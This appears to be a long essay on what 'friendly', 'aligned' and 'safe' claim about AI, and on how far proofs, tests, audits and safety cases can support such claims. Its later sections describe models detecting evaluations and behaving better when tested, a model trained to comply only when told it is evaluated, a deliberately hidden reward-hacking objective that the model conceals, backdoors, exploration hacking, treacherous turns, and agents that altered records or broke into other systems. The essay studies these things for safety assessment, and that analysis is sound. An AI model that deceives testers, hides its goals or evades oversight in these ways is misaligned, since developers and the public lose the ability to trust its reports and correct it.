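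Uncertainty about what researchers will discover is more likely to be irreducible. Nobody can fully describe next year's best training method without inventing it this year. But it may still be possible to forecast the pace of progress. GPT-4's developers used much smaller models to predict its loss without knowing what it would write.

The outcome also depends on choices that people haven't made yet. A company may stop a training run after an accident, or a government may limit what AI researchers are allowed to do. Nobody can learn those decisions in advance by studying software, but the people who make them can remove some of the uncertainty by making binding commitments. If every leading company committed to having people test each new model for six months before the model did any research, nobody would need to estimate whether the time between generations could fall to a week.

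Uncertainty about a system's goals is the hardest to remove. Developers can test each generation, but they mainly want to know what a system will do once it is so capable that people can no longer stop it. They can't test this for real, and a capable system may recognise a simulation, so no number of behavioural experiments would remove the uncertainty. Research into the inside of networks might remove it, but only if people learn to read a system's goals directly before anyone builds a system that capable.

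## What "friendly", "aligned" and "safe" claim

Developers who can't read a system's goals still need words to describe it, and they often choose words for what they hope it will be. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for doing this. A researcher would call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then assume that the program understood something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he advised researchers to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

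Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats another of McDermott's examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If the programmer renames the second term G1073, the program works exactly as before, but nobody would still think it knows anything about happiness.

Mitchell adds that researchers also name their tests this way. After machines beat the human score on tests with "reading comprehension" in the name, news outlets reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. The tests covered only a narrow part of reading, and a machine could often pass by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Models have improved greatly since 2021, but a test's name still isn't evidence of what the test measures.

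The same goes for "friendly". Suppose a programmer writes a function called FRIENDLINESS, which counts the thank-you messages an assistant receives. An assistant that maximises FRIENDLINESS sounds reassuring. If the function were called G0034, people would ask what it computes, and might notice that the assistant could write the messages itself.

### What people have meant by "friendly AI"

Chris Hallquist (2012), in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, proposed that people stop using the term and say what they mean instead. A commenter on his post listed earlier uses of the term, which differ a good deal.

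In 2001, Yudkowsky defined friendly AI by what a system does, as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. In a later chapter on global risk, he used the term for both a set of techniques and the AI they produce, which is created with specified motivations. In 2011, he described the problem as ensuring that the creation of a self-improving, eventually superintelligent system has a positive outcome. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. It may have the motivations its makers specified and still act harmfully, or it may act well and still lead to a bad outcome if a rival copies it carelessly.

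Other writers used "Friendly AI" for one particular design. In 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called it one of several approaches to giving AI morality, and in 2011 Mark Waser advertised an alternative as "safer" than Friendly AI. These comparisons would make little sense if the term covered every AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them.

By 2012 there were two further meanings. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon required a stable and desirable utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score for the agent to maximise. Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors wrote about AI designed to be low risk. Armstrong told Hallquist he thought surviving a superintelligence was the hard part and "all the nice stuff" would be easy to add. But an AI can be low risk without benefiting anybody, for example if it never does anything.

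The confusion affected arguments about actual proposals, such as a "Nanny AI" that would watch over humanity. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that building one might require solving every problem of Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser concluded in the discussion that a Nanny AI would therefore be a Friendly AI. Hallquist replied that this doesn't follow, because a team that could build a Nanny AI might have all the skills needed for a Friendly AI without having built one.

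People also hadn't settled how good the results must be for an AI to count as friendly. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, an AI remakes the world but leaves out something that people valued. He said he would probably press a button to swap the real world for that one, because people are dying now. A reader pointed out that this doesn't mean the AI should be called friendly.

### Looking for a better word

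Muehlhauser, who was then at MIRI, came to dislike the term "Friendly AI" himself. He considers several replacements in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*.

| Term | Muehlhauser's worry about it |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI | It sounds whimsical, as if MIRI were building the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO |
| Safe AGI | People will answer that making such a system safe is impossible |
| High-assurance AGI | Nobody will believe in assurance like that of train-control software |
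| AGI control | It may suggest enslaving conscious machines |
| Ethical AGI | It sounds too philosophical and seems to assume objective moral truths |
| Beneficial AGI | It sounds like talk about being nice, with no mathematics |

Muehlhauser settled on "AGI safety". In a long reply, someone, probably Yudkowsky, objected that "safe AI" makes people think of an ordinary AI with a conscience module added, when the whole system would need to be designed from the ground up. The writer also warned that technology enthusiasts hear "safety" as a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks. Muehlhauser answered that nobody expects the field of computer security to make computers perfectly secure, so "AGI safety" needn't imply a perfectly safe AGI.

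Most of these objections are about how a word will sound to researchers, officials or donors, which matters to an institute looking for support. One reader who discussed AI risk with parts of the UK government said he could never use "friendly AI" there without undermining his own points. But however good a word sounds, a buyer can't tell from it what a system will do.

### The parts of a claim

Evaluating a claim that a system is safe requires knowing which property is claimed, for which system and under which conditions, what evidence supports the claim, and whom the property benefits. The table fills in these parts for a vague claim and a precise one. The property in the last column comes from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), which gives it as an example of a safety requirement for a self-driving car. The software version, the roads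 and the test results are invented.

| | "Our assistant is safe" | A self-driving car changing lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Could mean polite answers, or no help with weapons | It doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s² |
| System | Could mean the model, the app, or next month's update | Version 4.2 of the software in one model of car |
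| Conditions | Not stated | Dry motorways in daylight, with others travelling at legal speeds |
| Evidence | Not stated | No violations in 50,000 simulated and 2,000 real lane changes |
| Good for whom | Not stated | Other road users within the speed limit |

Anyone can work out whether a lane change breaks the second claim. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and moves in front of a driver doing 30 m/s. If that driver takes a second to react, he gets 5 metres closer before he brakes. If he then brakes at 2 m/s², he takes 2.5 seconds to match the car's speed and gets another 6.25 metres closer. The car therefore needs to leave a gap of at least 11.25 metres. If it left only 8 metres, he would have to brake at more than 4 m/s² to avoid a collision.

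The gaps in the precise claim are also easier to find. For example, the claim doesn't cover the car's passengers or a driver who is slightly over the speed limit. A regulator who reads it can ask for a second requirement.

The conditions are much harder to state for a general assistant. Khlaaf recommends that developers specify an operational design domain, a term from the self-driving car industry for the circumstances in which a system should work properly. General models usually have none, and she argues that their many possible uses make their risks intractable to evaluate. A developer could instead make separate claims for separate uses, such as answering questions about bus timetables. The claims should also name the surrounding software, since OpenAI found that its public chatbot's instructions and software greatly reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure.

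### Why alignment and safety are different

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call a system aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. Alignment in this sense is about what the system aims at, while safety is about its effects, which also depend on how people use it.

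*Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) defines alignment in its glossary by the goals of an AI's users rather than its developer's intentions. The two may conflict in a bank's chatbot. If a customer wants a refund and the bank would rather keep the fee, a chatbot that quietly steers him away from the complaint form is aligned with the bank but not with the customer.

Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as a kind of safety. Engineers distinguish a system requirement, which describes what the system should do for the people who want it, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may do in the process. For example, a self-driving car could meet the system requirement of getting into the correct lane before a turn by forcing another driver off the road. She classes alignment with human values as a system requirement, and argues that developers who equate it with safety can neglect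 harm that comes from the intended behavior itself.

Khlaaf argues that even well-intentioned specifications lead to harms that nobody explored, especially in complex systems with unknown ways of failing. For the systems she discusses, this convincingly answers the objection that a fully aligned system would be safe because people also intend their systems not to hurt anyone. But alignment may matter much more to the safety of a very capable agent. Engineers can limit a car's speed whatever its software's goal is, but if an agent can get around any limit, its safety may depend mostly on its goals.

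"Aligned" also has a moral sense and a technical one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) write in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the public hears a promise of harmony between AI and human values, while researchers usually measure something narrower, such as how well a model's answers match people's recorded preferences. A company can advertise a "better aligned" model and, when challenged, say it meant only a higher score on such a measure. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and don't think it requires an intention to deceive, because institutions reward ambiguous words even when the speaker is sincere.

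### Hard cases

The definitions disagree about some systems.

| System | Friendly (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Aligned (Anwar and colleagues) | Safe (Khlaaf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical assistant that tries to help but gets doses wrong | No | Yes | No |
| A well-behaved assistant whose reasons nobody knows | So far | Unknown | Perhaps, in the conditions tested |
| A fraud program that does what its criminal makers want | No | Yes | No |
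| A benevolent superintelligence that nobody can dismiss | Yes | Yes, if its makers intended this | Depends on what counts as harm |

Suppose the medical assistant reads a patient's weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms. The patient weighs 70 kilograms, so any dose based on weight will be more than twice what it should be. This can happen even if the developers meant well and the assistant was pursuing their goal. Anwar and colleagues accept that an aligned system can fail because it isn't capable enough. A hospital that asked only whether the assistant was aligned would miss this problem.

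For the second case, *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) uses the term "weak alignment". A weakly aligned system might protect people's privacy without understanding what privacy means to them. Strong alignment would require it to recognise when a human value is at risk and why. Weak alignment is often enough, just as a thermostat keeps people comfortable without understanding comfort. But a system that has only learned to withhold home addresses may publish a photograph that shows someone's front door. An observer who sees only refusals can't tell whether the system understands privacy or learned some other goal in training that produces the same refusals.

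The fraud program does harm because its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants it to. Anwar and colleagues point out that alignment can make a system more dangerous if its developer wants it to be dangerous. Their definition of safety doesn't settle this case either, because it covers only unplanned harm, and the criminals planned theirs. Khlaaf's definition does cover the fraud, since she asks whether the system affects its environment harmfully, whatever anyone intended.

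### A benevolent master

The last case comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if computers got control and we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom:

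1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of their interests and opinions.
2. A superintelligence would have this power, because it could defeat any attempt to check it.
3. Its goodwill might stop it from using the power, but wouldn't remove it.
4. People living under a friendly superintelligence would therefore be unfree.

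Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would be a dictator, though a benevolent one, even if it interfered only for our good. He doesn't think it would be enough for the AI to consult people and carry out their wishes, like a civil service. Governments must listen to citizens because citizens can ultimately overthrow them, he argues, but nobody could overthrow the AI.

He has more trouble with an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm people. He says people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to, but he admits that this case pushes the theory to its limits. He thinks freedom would require an AI that cannot act against humanity, perhaps because its design prevents it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If its motives could never change, any mistake in its idea of our interests would also be permanent.

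Much of the argument depends on the second premise, which Sparrow takes from the literature on superintelligence without defending it. If people could switch the system off, his objection would be much weaker. People also value things other than freedom. Someone with a fatal disease might accept a master who could cure it, and Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, people should reconsider doing AI research at all. A designer who isn't persuaded can still learn from the argument that a system's benevolence and people's ability to dismiss it are separate properties, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

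### How "safety" has widened

Whether Sparrow's superintelligence is unsafe depends partly on whether safety covers a loss of freedom. In traditional engineering it wouldn't. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from a common engineering definition, under which a safe system doesn't cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines a harm's likelihood and severity. Since nobody can remove all risk, people have to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between industries.

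They argue that "safety" in AI has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of words connected with harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. People now also use it for milder acts (vertical creep) and for new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep).

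AI safety now covers a wider range of harms than traditional safety engineering did. It includes discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, which traditional safety engineers treated as secondary or didn't consider. It also includes less severe effects on health, such as anxiety or dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute this change largely to the technology. Engineers at a nuclear power station, for example, had no reason to worry about making people lonely, because a power station doesn't hold personal conversations with millions of people.

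Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good overall. It encourages developers to look for harms they would otherwise ignore. It could also improve safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, by making developers specify which harms they considered and for whom they reduced the risk. But the field has split into factions that disagree about what belongs in it. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for dealing with discrimination and retraining people who lose their jobs.

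When "safety" is defined broadly, a single score can also hide a decline in one part of it. Suppose a company averages the results of two tests. Its new model avoids offensive language in 90 per cent of cases, up from 70, but refuses requests for help with weapons in only 85 per cent, down from 95. The "safety score" rises from 82.5 to 87.5, although most people would consider the new model more dangerous. Fearnley and Habli also cite the worry that companies may present general gains in ability as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

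### In defence of broad words

In the comments on Hallquist's post, PhilGoetz claimed that the purpose of the term "Friendly AI" was to make people agree that it was good before they knew what it meant. Another commenter, fubarobfusco, compared friendly AI to quicksort, a method of sorting lists. Before anyone invented quicksort, a programmer could want a fast way to sort lists without being able to describe the method. Someone who could describe friendly AI in full detail would already have the program, so a name for something unfinished has to be vague.

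The comparison is only partly right. The programmer couldn't describe the method, but she could describe the result exactly, as the same items in ascending order. Anyone can check a list against this description. Nobody has an equally exact description of a future that is good for humanity, and Muehlhauser suggested in the same discussion that there might not be one. If the only way to build a beneficial superintelligence is to combine everyone's values and work out how they would develop, and nobody can make sense of that idea, then the goal itself may be incoherent.

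A goal can be stated precisely and still be impossible to achieve. People could say exactly what a general solution to the halting problem would do, but Turing proved that there isn't one. They wouldn't have learned this if they had refused to work on the problem until they knew it had a solution.

Broad words may also keep researchers from replacing a goal too early with something easier to measure. If researchers had to define "aligned" exactly today, they might well choose agreement with human ratings, because they can already calculate it. LaCroix and colleagues complain that such measures fall short of what the word suggests, and they can make that complaint only because the word still means more than the measure.

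*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts loaded terms as useful shorthand if people make their scope explicit. This is easier to do for a product than for a field of research. A laboratory can study "AI safety" for years without fully defining the term, but a company selling an assistant to hospitals has already chosen the model, the patients and the tasks, so it can say which errors it tested for and how often they occurred.

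## What proofs, tests and audits can establish

A hospital that knows what a company claims about its AI assistant still has to decide whether to believe the claim. A proof, if anyone could produce one, would cover every case. Tests cover only a sample of cases, and an audit depends on what the developer lets the auditors see and whether they look where the problems are.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply guarantees at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. They propose building each guarantee from three parts:

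- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that other people can check

Suppose a warehouse robot must always stop before it meets a person walking towards it. The world model contains four facts. The robot moves at no more than 2 m/s, its sensor reacts in 0.1 seconds, its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, and people walk at no more than 1.5 m/s. From top speed, the robot travels 0.2 metres before it brakes and another metre while braking, which takes 1.1 seconds in all. The person walks up to 1.65 metres in that time. Together they cover at most 2.85 metres, so the robot always stops in time if it brakes whenever somebody is within 3 metres.

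This proof holds for any route the robot's AI might plan, as long as the AI can't disable the brake. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this proof out, because engineers designed this one machine to be easy to check.

Where a full proof isn't possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a reliable upper limit on the probability that the AI breaks the specification, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. They also allow for several world models at once, since people may not know which is correct.

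Much of the visible progress since 2024 has been in verification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. This could let a company use code from an AI it doesn't trust, because the proof can be checked regardless of who wrote it. But somebody has to write the specification first, and it is much harder to specify that a program must not harm a patient than that it must sort a list.

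Dalrymple and colleagues say that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, though they point to theoretical proposals. A general assistant would also need a world model that includes the people who read its answers, and nobody has equations for how people behave that are comparable to those for the robot's brakes.

### The world model and the world

The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes a dry floor. If someone spills water in the warehouse and the brakes work only half as well, the robot will still be moving at just over 1 m/s when it meets a person who walks towards it from 3 metres away.

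Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from computing in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the protected cell. Researchers described this effect publicly in 2014. A designer who had written the proof ten years earlier would probably have left the effect out of their model of the computer.

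Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. For the robot, an engineer could assume very weak brakes and accept that it will often stop unnecessarily. Such assumptions deal with uncertainty about a known quantity, but they help much less with an effect nobody has thought of, and a system that searches for unusual strategies may be the first to find one.

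Yudkowsky and Soares don't demand a proof of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and probably wouldn't be worth obtaining if it were possible, because people should sometimes take justified risks. They object to building superintelligence because they consider disaster the normal outcome at the present level of knowledge, rather than a small risk. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would stop to discuss the seat belts.

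Anthropic also considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible". Proofs are still useful. The warehouse proof rules out every collision caused by a bad route on a dry floor, though the company still has to check whether its floors are dry. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an example of what theory can do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, though engineers still had to measure how strong their steel was.

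### Three thousand clean trials

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record would be surprising, with a chance of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit for any large number of trials without a failure. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from one in 5,000. A rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

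Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure. A company can tolerate 10,000 clumsy sentences, but probably not 10,000 deleted databases. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one per million miles, the car would have to drive three million miles without a failure.

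The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, making 3,000 trials. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, they count as only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The formula no longer applies if developers find a failure, train it away and run the same test again, because a clean second result is partly due to that training.

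### When real use differs from the tests

Suppose an assistant never fails on the kind of request its developers tested, but fails one time in ten on another kind that makes up 2 per cent of real use. Its overall failure rate is 0.2 per cent, twice the upper limit implied by the 3,000 trials. Another million trials of the same kind would make the developers more confident in the wrong figure.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in great detail for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Many users were trying to make it fail and told each other what worked, so they were not a random sample. A system may also change the conditions it operates in. For example, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they learn how carefully the cars behave, in which case the cars' past safety record would be a poor guide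 to their future safety.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A ten-minute test can't show what a model will do after ten hours without success, even if the model isn't deceptive.

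### Evaluation awareness

The difference between tests and real use is more troubling when the model can detect it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be from a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for random guessing.

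In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said, without being asked, that it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the network that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. So at least some of its good behaviour depended on believing that it was being tested.

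*Section 4a*, an online summary of a 2026 system card, reports that evaluation awareness was about 30 per cent higher in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes the rise more to how the model phrased its refusals than to a change in its reasoning, so the increase may partly reflect wording. Counting a model's remarks about being tested can also understate its awareness, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

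A clean test record can be misleading if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 1 per cent of the time in the other tests and in real use. In 3,000 trials, it would fail to recognise about 150 as tests. The chance that it behaves well in all 150 is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Developers would therefore have about a 22 per cent chance of seeing 3,000 clean trials from a model that would misbehave about 100,000 times in ten million real uses.

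The same reasoning shows that developers can limit how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and real use by making the two hard to tell apart. Suppose that nothing the model can observe would let it distinguish them with more than 55 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Then the probability of any particular action can differ between the two by at most 10 percentage points. If it differed by more, somebody could use the action itself to distinguish tests from real use with more than 55 per cent accuracy. In general, if the best possible accuracy is a, the difference is at most 2a − 1. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a more general version of this limit, in terms of how much information the surroundings reveal.

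Realistic tests are therefore worth building, but the limit is too loose to rule out rare disasters. To be sure that a dangerous action is at most 0.1 percentage points more common in real use than in tests, developers would have to keep the best possible accuracy at telling the two apart at or below 50.05 per cent.

Models also mistake real situations for simulations. Claude Mythos 5 did this with the real internet, and while it believed the scenario was fake, it behaved worse than people would want in a real one.

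### Aligned or merely compliant

Santos-Grueiro uses evaluation awareness to argue that no behavioural test can show that a model is aligned. His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. Models may behave differently depending on clues that they are in a test.
3. Two possible models behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

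If a model avoids harm in every test, the tester can't tell whether it avoids harm everywhere or only where somebody is checking. Repeating the same tests doesn't help, because both kinds of model would give the same results every time.

He illustrates this with two imagined agents that cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround a bridge. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other counts the guardrails and takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few. Both pass every test, so the earlier rule would put each agent's failure rate below 0.3 per cent. But half the layouts in real use have no guardrails, and the second agent takes the shortcut in those.

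He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when told explicitly that it was being evaluated and to behave differently when the prompt only implied this. Ordinary training was enough to produce this behavior. He presents the model as proof that such systems can exist, but it doesn't show how often they arise by accident.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion that tests can't separate two models follows almost directly from its third assumption, that the models agree on every test. The same limit applies to anything people test. Two bridges could carry every lorry in a trial and differ under the next one, and engineers rule this out using what they know about steel. Santos-Grueiro accepts that knowledge of how models tend to generalise, or of what happens inside them, might exclude the bad possibility. He also thinks tests establish limits on behaviour within the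 conditions tested.

A developer's level of concern should therefore depend on how likely training is to produce the second kind of model. In the poisoned-recipe experiments, misbehaviour appeared mainly when a question mentioned fishing, which shows that training can produce such a model even when nobody trains it to recognise tests.

### Danaher's reply to unlimited suspicion

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a capable AI with harmful goals realises that people are testing it and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. The philosopher John Danaher replied in 2015 with *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, which compares Bostrom's argument to one in the philosophy of religion.

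Bostrom argues that an AI may seem benevolent in tests without being benevolent. He even suggests that an AI might let people destroy it because it expects them to build a similar one afterwards. Sceptical theists reject a similar inference from how things seem. Some atheists argue that suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer dying in a forest fire where nobody will ever see it, probably is pointless, and that a good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are limited, so God may have a reason that we couldn't understand.

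Critics of sceptical theism argue that if any suffering may serve a hidden good, we can't know whether we ought to prevent it. Danaher thinks unlimited suspicion of AI may create a similar problem. If no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence, because a hidden plan could explain any reassuring result, then testing is pointless. One could take this as a reason to reject the argument for such suspicion, or as an even stronger reason never to build such a system. Danaher doesn't choose between these responses, and says there are still legitimate worries about AI despite his criticism. He wants people to agree on standards for claims about what a superintelligence could do or would probably do.

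In probability theory, a passed test is evidence that a system is harmless to the extent that a harmful system would have been less likely to pass it. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A harmful model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, and a harmless one always passes. A harmful model would pass all 20 about 36 per cent of the time, so if the model passes them all, the developer should lower the probability that it is harmful from 50 to about 26 per cent. If a harmful model were certain to pass every test, the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

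Bostrom's argument is therefore strong for a system that deceives perfectly but much weaker for one that makes mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter their records, but investigators could still read their reasoning. Such evidence becomes less useful as models get better at hiding things, and nobody knows in advance exactly when it will stop being useful.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

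Auditors can look at more than a model's answers. To find out how much this helps, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a bad goal and asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their errors. The organisers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such errors, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal when asked.

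Four teams then investigated without knowing what the goal was. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and used a tool that breaks the network's activity into features people can often interpret. One method was to find features that were active when the model did something odd, such as adding chocolate where it didn't belong, and then see which documents activated the same features.

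Three out of three is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The teams also knew they were playing a game, so they had good reason to expect to find something, whereas an auditor of a normal model doesn't know whether to keep looking. And documents in the training data described the goal, which might not be true of a goal that arose by accident.

People are too slow to audit every model this way, so Anthropic built AI agents to do it. In the same exercise, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the figure rose to 42 per cent. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because if the chance of detection is 13 per cent, a model with one would still pass 87 per cent of the time.

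*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose, such as secret loyalty to a country. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help an auditing agent that could choose when to use them. The agent did best with tools that generated varied questions for the model, and tools for looking inside the model were less useful. This seems to conflict with the earlier exercise, although human experts may be better than an agent at using a network's features.

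The training method also had a large effect on detection. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples, and stronger training in concealment made models even harder to catch. The 2025 exercise used invented documents, so its result may be too optimistic for other cases.

An insider could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a backdoor can be made cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

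### How a safety case joins the evidence

No single kind of evidence is enough, so a developer has to explain how the different kinds fit together. It can do so in a safety case, a document that operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long written.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a possible safety case for an AI slightly better than people at AI research. They worry that it might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. In their example, one copy of the system answers the company's questions but can't run any code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

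People may be unable to check such a paper directly, so the developers train the model by debate. A "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an "estimator" gives each claim a probability. The debate then narrows to one small claim that a person can judge. The scoring is meant to make honest answers the best strategy for both sides and to counter a known trick, in which an argument's flaw is hidden so well that neither debater could find it with the computing power available.

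The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the system play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share small.
4. The company can tolerate errors at that rate.

The first claim can fail if the model avoids certain good actions during training so that training never strengthens them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. They chose a sealed data centre because of the fourth claim. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, 1,000 answers contain about ten errors, which careful researchers may be able to tolerate. If a single wrong answer could cause a disaster, all 1,000 would have to be right, and the chance of that is about one in 23,000.

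Doubts about the four claims add up. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent. Adding a separate argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments are each 80 per cent likely to be sound, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with evidence from tests and from inside the network. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case from their sketch.

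This independence is hard to achieve and can easily be wrongly assumed. Two sets of tests may look like separate arguments, but if the model can detect that both are tests, the same weakness undermines both.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. That is sensible, given that unreleased models broke into other companies' systems that summer. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

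By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI doesn't rely fully on a model's alignment during training, so it keeps models off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These precautions are closer to the warehouse robot's brake than to a claim about the model's goals, but they are software, and a clever opponent is attacking them.

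The company both writes the argument and judges it. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, which gives some protection against haste. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has to convince an outside regulator who can refuse a licence.

### The "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" and refers to the company's August report for the reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is built much like a safety case. Its main claims include these:

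| Claim | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| The models can do serious harm covertly | Unlikely |
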